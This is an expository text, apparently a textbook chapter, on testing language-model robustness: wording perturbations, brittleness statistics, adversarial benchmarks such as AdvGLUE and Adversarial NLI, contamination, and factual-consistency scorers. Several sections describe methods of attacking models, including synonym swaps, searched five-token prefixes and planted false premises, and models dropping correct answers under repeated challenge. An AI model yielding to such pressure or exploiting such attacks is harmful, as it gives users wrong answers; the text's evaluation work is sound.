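Romanou and colleagues released Brittlebench in March 2026, and have since revised it, to test whether the strongest models still had this weakness. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways. Word-level changes include typos, split words and extra spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanation of the question, and GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. The table gives the percentage points each model lost under the most damaging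 change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks:

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

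Word-level changes lowered the commercial models' scores about as much as the open models', but padding lowered them much less. These drops are upper estimates because they come from the worst change in each group, and some of the changes are severe. For example, the typo program by default has a 50% chance of altering each word, and few people make that many typos. The averages also cover only six benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's loss to paraphrase runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

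Reasoning step by step helped only a little in the one case examined closely. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.79 points to the most harmful word-level changes when it answered directly, and 2.38 when it reasoned first. Combinations of changes did more damage. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, some pairs cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 45%, and the result depended on their order.

Brittlebench also separates brittleness from item difficulty. Some questions are hard for a model in every version, while others switch between right and wrong when only the wording changes. If $\bar{c}_i$ is the share of versions of question $i$ that the model gets right, the variance of the right-or-wrong results splits into two parts:

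$$\underbrace{\bar{A}(1-\bar{A})}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar{c}_i-\bar{A})^2}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar{c}_i(1-\bar{c}_i)}_{\text{brittleness}}.$$

The brittleness score is the last term divided by the total. A question the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the last term. In the ten-question example, the total is 0.179, of which 0.112 is item difficulty and 0.067 is brittleness, so the brittleness score is 37%. Romanou and colleagues found scores of roughly 50% for most open models and above 25% for the commercial ones.

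The brittleness score is a share of the total variance, not the fraction of answers that change, so it can rise when a model improves. Suppose the model in the example starts correctly answering all three wordings of the question it always got wrong. Its other answers vary as before, but the total variance shrinks, so the score rises from 37% to 58%. Testers should therefore report the brittleness term itself along with its share of the total.

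Romanou and colleagues find that brittleness accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models have now learned the material, so their remaining errors come mainly from wording. This is plausible for MMLU, but on GPQA, weaker models may be guessing, and guesses also change when the wording does.

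### When a drop is not brittleness

Kostić and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about paraphrase. They tested 23 models on MMLU, AMEGA, and 1,000 questions from the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD. They used Llama 3.3-70B to make two altered copies of each benchmark, one with words replaced by synonyms and one with the same words but different grammar, such as passive instead of active voice. A parsing program first identified which grammatical changes each sentence allowed. Synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.72 percentage points on average, while grammatical changes lowered them by only 1.64. Kostić and colleagues infer that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of language.

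That inference holds only if the synonyms are harmless, and the paper's own example casts doubt on this. The original question is about Abraham Maslow's view that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the altered version, this becomes "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value", another technical term, becomes "Anticipation-benefit". The model's instructions were to preserve specialist terms, but the paper describes no human check that it did. The correct option is unchanged, but a psychology student would find the new question harder.

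Llama 3.3-70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues replaced words with synonyms. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword questions with different vocabulary, and the same model lost only 0.8 points on average across six benchmarks, including MMLU. Three annotators rated a sample of GPT-4o's paraphrases, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The comparison is rough because the two sets of benchmarks differ, but the quality of the rewriting probably explains much of the gap.

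Rewriting can also make questions easier. Romanou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o may have paraphrased the questions into language that models handle well, in which case the small drops in performance understate how sensitive models are to wording. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) covers 3.24 million combinations of prompts and examples, from 120 tasks and five chat models, and reports that certain kinds of rewording could improve performance over the original prompt. Gains from easier versions can then cancel out losses from harder ones in the average score.

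Scoring programs also create false drops. In Brittlebench, a program reads only the letter a model places between two answer markers, so a correct answer outside the markers gets no credit. This probably explains part of Llama 3.1-8B's worst result, an accuracy of 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and had quotation marks at both ends. Random guessing among four or five options would score 20% to 25%, so many of the model's replies must have contained no answer the program could read.

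The same problem may affect the results for Claude Opus 4.5. In the main results, typos, deleted function words and runs of extra spaces lowered its score by 5.1 points on average. In the separate analysis of step-by-step reasoning, Romanou and colleagues left out every question whose answer the program failed to extract, and the drop for direct answers was 2.8 points. They also weighted the benchmarks differently in that analysis, so failed extraction may explain only some of the difference.

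Whether an unreadable answer is a real failure depends on the use. A patient would not mind a missing marker, but software that passes the dose to another program might stop working. Testers should count unreadable replies separately and check a sample by hand. They can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities a model gives to each option instead of reading its reply. Sadrieh warns that this can hide brittleness, because the right option may remain the most probable even when the model would have written something else.

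When Romanou and colleagues split words in the instructions of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, models copied the broken words into their programs. Variable names such as "numbe r" stopped the programs from running, even where the logic was sound. Word-level changes reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model did fail to ignore noise, but the drop is weak evidence about its ability to solve the problems.

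Random variation can also make a model look brittle when it isn't. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly on each run, and the wording makes no difference. Over five versions its mean accuracy would still be about 95%, but its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly in all five versions, would be $0.95^5$, or about 77%. The tester has to run each version several times to separate the variance due to wording from the variance due to item difficulty and run-to-run noise. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, and they acknowledge that their brittleness figures are therefore upper bounds. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* ran each accepted paraphrase four times and found no reliable shift in any of four models, though it limits that finding to the rewrites it tested.

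Noise also makes it hard to tell how much rewording affects leaderboards. Romanou and colleagues report that a single perturbation changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases, but this includes swaps between nearly tied models. Kostić and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. When words were replaced with synonyms, $\tau$ was 0.98 on MMLU, 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA. They conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are fragile. However, the three tests also differ in length, with 15,858, 1,000 and 135 questions, and chance reorders close competitors more often on a short test. On MMLU, scores fell by almost eight points but the ranking barely changed, so a buyer comparing those models would have seen nearly the same ranking with the original questions.

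A model can also appear stable because it is always wrong, like the summariser that writes "four a day" for every version of the leaflet. Sadrieh therefore also measures variation over solvable questions alone, meaning those the model gets right in at least one version. In the ten-question example, this excludes the one question the model never answers correctly.

The same effect undermines one of the findings of Kostić and colleagues. They report a strong correlation (0.84) between a model's size and how much accuracy it loses on MMLU when words are replaced with synonyms, and conclude that larger models are less robust on this task. But the smallest model they tested scored only 13.3% on the original questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall. The 20 models other than the three smallest each lose between about 10% and 15% of their original score,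 and the largest models are near the bottom of that range.

### Worst case or average

Cao and colleagues argue that a model's worst performance across prompts is more informative than its average, because it gives a lower bound on what the model can do. They found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, about 45 points below its best. Patients do not know which wording suits the model and cannot tell from an answer whether they chose a bad one, so they could be given the wrong dose even by a model with a high average score.

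The main weakness of worst-case accuracy is that it depends on how many versions of a question the tester tries. Adding a version can lower the score but never raise it, so a score over three wordings is not comparable with one over ten. A single faulty rewrite also makes a question count as a failure, even if the model answers every other version correctly. Average accuracy is less sensitive to both problems. If the versions are a fair sample of what users write, it also estimates how often users will get a right answer. But the perturbations in most benchmarks are not such a sample. Romanou and colleagues, for example, count typos and padding in the same score without knowing how often either occurs in practice.

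"Worst case" can also refer to the worst wording for the whole test, as in the comparison of Llama 2 prompts, or to the worst wording for each question, as in HELM. Sadrieh shows that the first can hide much of the second. The gap between the best and worst wording of a question, averaged over all questions, is always at least as large as the gap between the best and worst wording of the whole test. The interaction fraction is the part of the first gap that the second does not account for:

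$$\rho=1-\frac{\max_j A_j-\min_j A_j}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(\max_j c_{ij}-\min_j c_{ij}\right)}.$$

In the example, three of the ten questions change with the wording, so the denominator is 0.3. The spread is 0.2, which makes $\rho$ one third. Sadrieh found an average $\rho$ of 54% across 11 datasets and four small models. For most of these datasets, no single wording was best for every question, so choosing a better prompt could remove only part of the problem. But random guessing also produces a high $\rho$, because it changes answers without favouring any wording. The highest values may therefore partly reflect tasks the models could not do.

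The most useful figure depends on who chooses the wording. If a developer writes one fixed prompt for the leaflet model, that prompt's accuracy matters most, and the spread across wordings indicates how much the developer could gain by trying others. If patients write their own questions, the average over realistic wordings is the best estimate of how often the model will help them. Where one wrong answer could cause serious harm, testers should also report the worst result for each question and how many versions they tried. Publishing the full table of right and wrong answers lets readers calculate all of these figures and see which questions the model got wrong.

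## Testing robustness to adversarial inputs and unfamiliar data

So far the tester has chosen the changes without looking at the model's answers. In an adversarial test, the tester searches for changes that make the model fail. For the leaflet model, that might mean trying hundreds of small edits to one question and keeping the edit that produces a wrong dose. This shows whether the model fails on inputs close to ordinary ones. A distribution-shift test uses material unlike the model's training data, such as leaflets for drugs approved last month, and needs no search. It measures how often the model fails on a new kind of material.

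### Searching for failures

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test items that a model answers correctly under every edit that preserves the correct answer. There are far too many such edits to test them all, so a search finds only some of the failures. The measured score is therefore an upper limit on the true accuracy, provided that the edits found do preserve the answer. Searching also takes many model runs, and some methods need access to the model's internals, so benchmark designers often search against a stand-in model and give the resulting items to every model they want to compare.

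In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used this method to build the AdvGLUE benchmark from GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. Their stand-ins were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. A typical word-level attack finds the words that most influence the stand-in's answer and replaces them with typos or near-synonyms. Sentence-level attacks rearrange the grammar or add a distraction, such as a random web address. The benchmark also includes human-written items from earlier tests.

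Automatic filters kept a generated item only if it fooled all the stand-in models and, for word-level attacks, changed no more than 15% of the words. Five annotators then labelled each remaining item. An item entered the benchmark if at least four of them agreed on a label that matched the original one.

The automatic filters removed about 60–80% of the generated items. Annotators then rejected 50–70% of the rest, 30–40% for lack of agreement and 20–30% because the label had changed. According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or mislead people, but that figure covers the whole pipeline, including items rejected only because they didn't fool a second model, which may be valid. The transfer filter probably also inflates the annotators' rejection rate. If an edit changes the right answer, every competent model will be marked wrong against the old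 label, so faulty items pass that filter easily.

Even the lower figure is a serious problem for any adversarial test without human checks. An attack might replace "at most three tablets" with "at least three tablets", and a model that reads the new sentence correctly would be marked wrong. If 20 of 100 edited items have a new right answer, a model that answers every item correctly scores 80%, and the tester wrongly records 20 robustness failures. TextFooler, which swaps in near-synonyms, fooled the stand-ins on 95% of the film-review items they had originally got right, but only 9% were both successful and still in the dataset after all the filtering.

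The filtered benchmark, AdvGLUE, was still very hard for models that had not been used to find its examples. ELECTRA, for example, averaged 93.2% on GLUE but 41.7% on AdvGLUE, so several models shared many of the same weaknesses. The AdvGLUE score does not estimate how often ELECTRA fails in use, however, since most items were chosen because similar models got them wrong.

### People as adversaries

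In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked people to write statements that a model would misclassify. Given a short passage, the model had to decide whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each writer received a passage and a target label and wrote a statement to match. The writer saw the model's prediction at once and could keep trying until the model got it wrong, with up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties. Only statements that had fooled the model and passed this check went into the test sets. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new material and began another round.

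People who write test statements find failures that swapping words would miss. For example, one passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

The table gives accuracy on the test set from each round. Guessing would score 33%.

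| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard training (opponent in round 1) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, standard training | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa, extra data and round 1 (opponent in round 2) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, extra data and rounds 1–2 (opponent in round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |

BERT scores zero in round 1 because the researchers kept only the items it got wrong. RoBERTa's 47.6% with the same training is therefore a poor measure of how much more robust it is. In round 2 the writers tried to fool RoBERTa models instead, and BERT beats the RoBERTa opponent by almost ten points, although it is the weaker model on ordinary tests of the task. An adversarial set disadvantages the model it was made against and, to a lesser degree, related models.

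A fairer comparison is to let new writers attack each model and report how often they succeed. In round 1, 18.3% of the statements led to a confirmed error by the model. The share fell to 8.1% in round 2 and was 8.6% in round 3, which used more varied passages. The average time needed to find a confirmed error rose from 199 seconds in round 1 to 355 in round 2. Nie and colleagues point out that these rates are comparable only if the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult. Repeating the exercise for every new model is also expensive, so most testers reuse a fixed set.

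### Old attacks on newer models

A fixed set of adversarial inputs becomes a weaker test over time because later models may not share the weaknesses of the old ones and may have others. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in GPT-4, which scored 78.2% on AdvGLUE. They then made a new set, AdvGLUE++, by running word-level attacks against newer stand-in models, including a small chat model called Alpaca. GPT-4 scored only 55.6% on the items made against Alpaca.

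About half of that drop comes from one task, deciding whether two questions are duplicates. GPT-4's accuracy on it fell from 92.2% to 23.1%, far below chance. The attack may have been very effective, or it may have changed the right answers, since replacing one word in one of two matching questions can give them different meanings. In AdvGLUE, filtering removed about 96% of the successful attacks on this task, a larger share than on any other. The drop on AdvGLUE++ is therefore good evidence that AdvGLUE had become too easy, but a poor estimate of how fragile GPT-4 was. Researchers still use AdvGLUE++. For example, *Decomposed Trust* (2025) measures the robustness of compressed models by how much accuracy they lose between GLUE and AdvGLUE++.

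Attacks designed against the tested model itself can still sharply reduce its accuracy. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) used access to the models' internals to search for short prefixes to mathematics problems. A prefix of five tokens, or word fragments, cut the GSM8K accuracy of CODI, a model that does its intermediate reasoning in internal states instead of written steps, from 56.0% to 3.9%. Two models that write out their steps lost about 15 points each. Because a prefix leaves the problem itself intact, it is less likely than a synonym substitution to change the correct answer. However, these models are small, and outsiders cannot run the same search on a commercial model whose internals are secret.

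For commercial models, testers usually write misleading inputs instead. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that leading chatbots answered well-formed questions about emerging news with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers planted factual errors in six-option questions, Grok 4 scored 70.0% and GPT-5 scored 19.0%. GPT-5's score stayed between 12% and 28% on all four days, so a single bad batch cannot explain it. Some questions may be faulty because another model, Gemini 3 Flash, generated them, but Grok 4's score suggests that most had a findable answer. This tests equivariance, because the right response changes when the premise is false.

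A model that answers accurately at first may still change its answers under pressure. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested this by repeatedly challenging models' answers. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy, 94.9%, but averaged 86.3% over the rounds of pressure. GPT-5.2 started at 82.3% and averaged 96.3%. The averages probably cover only questions that a model first answered correctly, since pressure to change an answer would hardly raise accuracy by 14 points. If so, they measure how well a model keeps its correct answers, and a buyer would need both the initial accuracy and the average.

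### Unfamiliar data when the training data are secret

To establish a distribution shift, a tester has to compare the test data with the training data. Researchers could do this when they trained a model on one public dataset and tested it on another. But the developers of large chat models train them on much of the web and rarely publish the data, so an outsider can't tell whether a given text is new to a model, or even whether its style is unusual. Testers instead use data that is probably unfamiliar to the model, and they are guessing when they call it "out of distribution".

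One substitute for unfamiliar data is text in an unusual style. For DecodingTrust, Wang and colleagues rewrote 872 film-review sentences in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible and Romantic poetry. With the more conservative of two rewriting methods, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 84.5% in the biblical style and to 90.4% in the style of tweets, which the researchers included because tweets are common online. Roughly four of the ten points lost in the biblical style may therefore come from rewriting of any kind, including sentences that lost their original sentiment, and only the other six may have much to do with style. Even those six are doubtful evidence of a shift in the strict sense, because the Bible and Shakespeare are all over the web and at most a film review written in their style is unfamiliar.

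Another substitute is the date, because a model cannot have memorised a report of an event that happened after its training ended. Wang and colleagues compared 855 news questions from 2020 with 263 from early 2023. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 20.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 73.5% to 44.5%. Plain accuracy makes GPT-3.5 look far more robust because it counts unanswered questions as wrong, and GPT-4 declined to answer 72.6% of the newer questions. When GPT-4 did answer, it was right 73.6% of the time, compared with 69.2% for GPT-3.5.

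The newer questions also required facts that neither model could have learned, and not knowing those facts is hardly a sign of brittleness. Recent questions are better evidence about robustness if they require a model to apply a familiar skill to new material, such as finding the dose in a leaflet that the tester supplies. They have to be newer than the training data of every model compared, so designers must keep replacing them.

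### Old problems with new numbers

Researchers can generate new versions of existing problems instead of waiting for new material. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, plus conditions that keep the answers sensible. They filled each template 50 times, which gave 50 tests of 100 problems each, and ran 25 models on them. Changing the numbers changes the answer but not the steps needed to reach it, so a model that can solve the original should be able to solve the copies.

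Accuracy varied between the 50 tests by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the scores on the copies, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drop. They also hypothesised that current models could not reason logically and instead replicated steps from their training data.

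GSM-Symbolic also tested models on math problems with an added clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Models subtracted those five from the total, even though smaller kiwis still count. With such clauses, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by over 65%, and the accuracy of much stronger models also fell substantially.

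In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue that variation between test scores is expected. If a model solves each problem with probability $p$, its score on $N$ independent problems has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For $p=0.8$ and $N=100$, that is four percentage points, and scores on 50 such tests will typically span about 18 points. The observed ranges are narrower, probably because some templates are reliably easy for a model and others reliably hard.

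Ivanova and colleagues also question whether the new problems are as easy as the old. In the paper's example template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals from 100 to 500. Larger numbers make addition errors more likely. For Phi-3.5-mini, they estimated the chance of getting all the arithmetic right at 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template.

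Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the full dataset. They confirmed that its numbers are systematically larger than the originals, and reran 20 of the open models. For each model they fitted

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{correct})=\beta_0+\beta_1 v+\beta_2\gamma+u_t,$$

where $v$ is 1 for a regenerated problem and 0 for an original, $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the problem, and $u_t$ is the difficulty of template $t$. Without the $\gamma$ term, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Including it removed the significance for four of those eight.

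The remaining failures had different causes. The drop for phi-2 disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. For gemma-2b, it disappeared when the worked examples listed all the given quantities first, which suggests that the model had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Długosz and colleagues found explanations other than patterns learned in training for all but two models.

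This is a strong case against the general claim that language models cannot reason, but it does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a drop of several points can easily fall short of statistical significance. The agreement among 21 models also does not prove that the models were affected, since they all answered the same 100 originals, which may have been easier than the copies.

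*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the irrelevant-clause test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their set, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses. Accuracy again fell sharply on the full set of 945 usable problems. GPT-5.5 then removed the problems whose added clause a sensible person might take into account, such as a remark that some basketball scores had later been corrected. On the remaining 117 problems, accuracy fell by at most two points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

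Much of the original effect may therefore come from faulty items, as in AdvGLUE before human filtering. But the evidence is weaker than the post suggests, because a test with 117 problems could miss a true loss of a few points, and the filter may have kept the clauses that were easiest to ignore. A second model acting as auditor would have kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%. The kiwi problem shows why auditors disagree, since small kiwis still count as kiwis, but a reader may wonder why the problem mentions their size.

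Altering a problem can still lower models' scores when the problem is harder or in another language. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) generates variants of olympiad-style problems from written-out symbolic solutions, for instance by putting the same mathematics in another setting or making the problem unsolvable. It reports drops for frontier models only as examples, which show that such failures occur but not how common they are. MGSM-Pro, a dataset described on Kosei Uemura's page at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, applies the template method in nine languages. Scores dropped sharply in many languages with little training data when the digits changed, so robustness in English may not carry over to other languages.

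Testers should decide how to report such results based on what they changed in the problems. *Seirênes* (2026) reports plain accuracy on MATH-Perturb, which alters the structure and numbers of competition problems, but reports the loss of accuracy on GSMIR, which adds irrelevant sentences to GSM8K-style problems. This makes sense because a loss of accuracy measures robustness only if both versions are equally hard, and changing the numbers or structure can make the problem itself harder.

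### Contamination

Contamination can make a model look robust when it isn't. Suppose a model has memorised that the answer to the toy problem is 14. Adding typos or changing the child's name doesn't affect the answer, so the model passes every invariance test without doing any arithmetic. If the numbers change, the memorised answer is wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that new names did little harm and new numbers did more. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, but so would larger numbers, because they make the arithmetic harder.

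Robustness tests can leak into training data. After training on all three rounds of Adversarial NLI together with standard data, RoBERTa scored 73.8% on the round 1 test set, up from 47.6%. The test items were new but came from the same data-collection effort, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the writers. The model scored 49.7% on items by writers who contributed only to the test sets, compared with 53.7% across all three test sets. Templates carry the same risk. The GSM-Symbolic templates are public, so a developer can generate unlimited practice problems that differ from the test only in names and numbers.

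Designers can reduce the risk of contamination by withholding test items. About a tenth of AdvGLUE is public, and the rest is on a server to which developers submit their models. The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for test items, but usually only the developer can do that. Ivanova and colleagues cite a call for developers to publish the overlap between their training data and test sets. Outsiders can write a private test that closely matches a public one and see whether models do worse on it. GSM1K, for example, was written to match GSM8K.

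It is hard to make the twin test exactly as difficult as the public one. One way to check is to include a model whose training ended before the public test appeared. Suppose a recent model scores 90% on the public test and 78% on the twin, while the older model scores 70% and 66%. The older model cannot have memorised either test, so its four-point gap suggests that the twin is slightly harder. That leaves eight points of the recent model's 12-point gap as possible contamination. This subtraction assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores equally, which is doubtful when one model is much stronger. For the oldest public tests, there may also be no earlier model good enough for the comparison.

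## Testing whether text agrees with a given source

To test factual consistency, a tester gives the model a document and a request, such as "summarise this leaflet" or "how many tablets may I take?". A scorer then checks whether the document supports the claims in the model's response.

Older metrics counted the words that a model's summary shared with one written by a person. Suppose the person wrote "Take at most three tablets a day". The incorrect summary "Take at most four tablets a day" matches six of the seven words and scores 86% on ROUGE-1, which counts single-word matches. "Do not exceed three tablets daily" is correct but shares only "three" and "tablets" with the person's summary, so it scores 31%. Word overlap gives every word the same weight, but a factual error is often just one wrong number, one wrong name or a missing "not".

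### Checking each sentence by entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Adversarial NLI tested whether models could recognise this relation between a passage and a statement. A consistency scorer can use the same kind of model, with the document as the passage and the summary as the statement.

FactCC, which Kryściński and colleagues released in 2019, is a BERT classifier trained on artificial errors. A program took sentences from news articles and made them inconsistent by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or adding or removing a negation. For consistent examples, it translated sentences into another language and back, which usually changes the wording but keeps the meaning. This method produces plenty of training data without human labels. However, the classifier learns to catch the program's errors, and language models make other kinds, such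 as attaching the adult dose to the instructions for children.

SummaC, by Laban and colleagues (2022), addressed a mismatch in length. Entailment models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences and do poorly when the passage is a whole document. SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. If $e_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and the summary has $N$ sentences, the basic version computes

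$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i e_{ij}.$$

The maximum finds the best support for each summary sentence, and the formula then averages these maxima. Here is an invented example with three source sentences across the top and two summary sentences down the side:

| | "It relieves joint pain." | "Take one tablet every eight hours, at most three a day." | "Patients with kidney disease should ask a doctor first." | Maximum |
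|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take no more than three tablets a day." | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| "People with kidney disease may take two a day." | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The mean of the maxima is (0.94 + 0.20)/2 = 0.57, and the minimum is 0.20. The mean measures how well the source supports the summary overall, which is useful for comparing models over thousands of summaries but misleading for one leaflet. With a pass mark of 0.5, this summary passes although half of it is invented and dangerous, and two sentences that each scored 0.57 would get the same result. The minimum lets the pharmacist find the sentence about kidney disease immediately. But because it depends on a single score, one mistake by the entailment model can make a good summary fail, and such a mistake is more likely in a long summary.

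Taking the maximum over source sentences has a similar weakness, because a long document offers more chances for an accidental match. A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a small trained network that uses the distribution of all the scores for a summary sentence. Neither version works well when support for a claim is spread over several source sentences. If one part of the leaflet gives the limit as three tablets a day and another gives the strength of each tablet as 200 mg, "at most 600 mg a day" follows only from the two together.

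### Asking both texts the same questions

QAGS, which Alex Wang, Cho and Lewis introduced in 2020, picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and one model writes questions that have them as answers. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average word overlap between the paired answers. If the summary gives a daily limit of four tablets and the source gives three, the question might be "How many tablets can patients take a day?", and the two answers would differ. A person can see what went wrong by reading the question and its answers, which is harder with an entailment probability.

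Each step can also fail. The first model may write a nonsensical question, the second may misread the leaflet, and word overlap counts "doctor" and "physician" as different answers. Fabbri and colleagues tested these components separately and built QAFactEval (2022) from the best of them. The choice of question-writing model and a classifier that detects questions the source cannot answer both mattered a great deal. QAFactEval improved on earlier question-based scorers by an average of 14% on SummaC's collection of labelled summaries. Combining it with entailment scores helped further, so the two methods evidently catch somewhat different errors.

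All these scorers check what the summary contains, so a summary that leaves out the kidney warning can get full marks if the source supports every sentence in it. Testers must measure omissions separately.

### Giving the job to a judge model

A judge model needs no special training for the task, since the tester can describe it in a prompt, but the wording of that prompt greatly affects the verdicts. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven prompt templates on about 400 responses with human labels. Under one template, GPT-4o gave a single verdict on the whole response and passed 94% of the responses that people had marked as unsupported. Under another, it had to label every sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or in no need of support, and quote the evidence. It then passed only 32% of the unsupported responses, but it also rejected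 17% of the good ones, up from 1%.

The template that worked best for GPT-4o includes an example in which the source says that apples are red and bananas are yellow. "Bananas are green" contradicts the source, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. The judge may use world knowledge only where it is "truly trivial".

### How often scorers agree with people

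Researchers test a scorer by running it on texts that people have already labelled. TRUE, by Honovich and colleagues (2022), standardised this test by converting the labels of 11 existing datasets, covering summaries, dialogues and paraphrases among others, to yes or no. It measured each scorer by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best single scorers, which came from both the entailment and the question-based families, averaged roughly 0.8.

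TRUE predates the use of chat models as judges, and later comparisons differ widely on how good those judges are. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judge models on SummaC's datasets and reported balanced accuracy, the average of a scorer's accuracy on consistent texts and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. Guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.1 scored 59.1% on a single run and 61.4% by majority vote over three runs. Newer and larger judges generally did better, but results varied greatly from one dataset to another.

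*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, tested much stronger judges. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched the human verdict on about 91% of items, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.77 and 0.79, at a cost of 1.6 to 3.2 US cents per question. *DocScope* concludes that this yes-or-no task is largely saturated for frontier judges, but its annotators labelled individual facts. Judging a whole response is harder because one overlooked error makes the verdict wrong, and agreement on that task is much lower, as the FACTS figures below show.

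Researchers who report agreement figures also assume that the judge and the annotators did the same task. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examined how researchers use SummEval, a standard set of human-rated summaries. The original annotators compared five summaries of an article side by side, while later studies had judges rate one summary alone or choose between two. The definitions also changed. For example, one study told the judge that the lowest mark for fluency, one of the four qualities rated, meant "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The same caution applies to consistency, which is another of the four.

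### Scorers that reward copying

A summary made of sentences copied from the source is nearly always consistent with it, so scorers can do well on labelled data by detecting copying, without checking any facts. In 2022, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto found evidence that several scorers relied on word overlap, length and how predictable the text was. These scorers made many mistakes when ranking systems that paraphrased the source. A scorer that relies on copying can miss a changed digit in a copied sentence and wrongly penalise an accurate paraphrase.

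In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) used a simple classifier to separate summaries that could be labeled correctly from surface features from those that needed closer reading. All the metrics they tested did substantially worse on the second group. Some metrics' scores changed more after harmless edits than after an error was corrected. The researchers could also raise most scores by appending sentences with no real content.

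Padding can raise a summary's score under the SummaC formula. If the model adds a third sentence, "This leaflet is about a medicine", and the entailment model gives it 0.98, the mean rises from 0.57 to 0.71 although the false claim about kidney disease is still there. The minimum stays at 0.20. Prompted judge models were less affected by such tricks, but Ramprasad and Wallace warn that these judges may rely on information learned in training instead of the source. A judge trained on text that gives the usual dose of a drug might pass a summary that states that dose, even if the leaflet sets a lower one.

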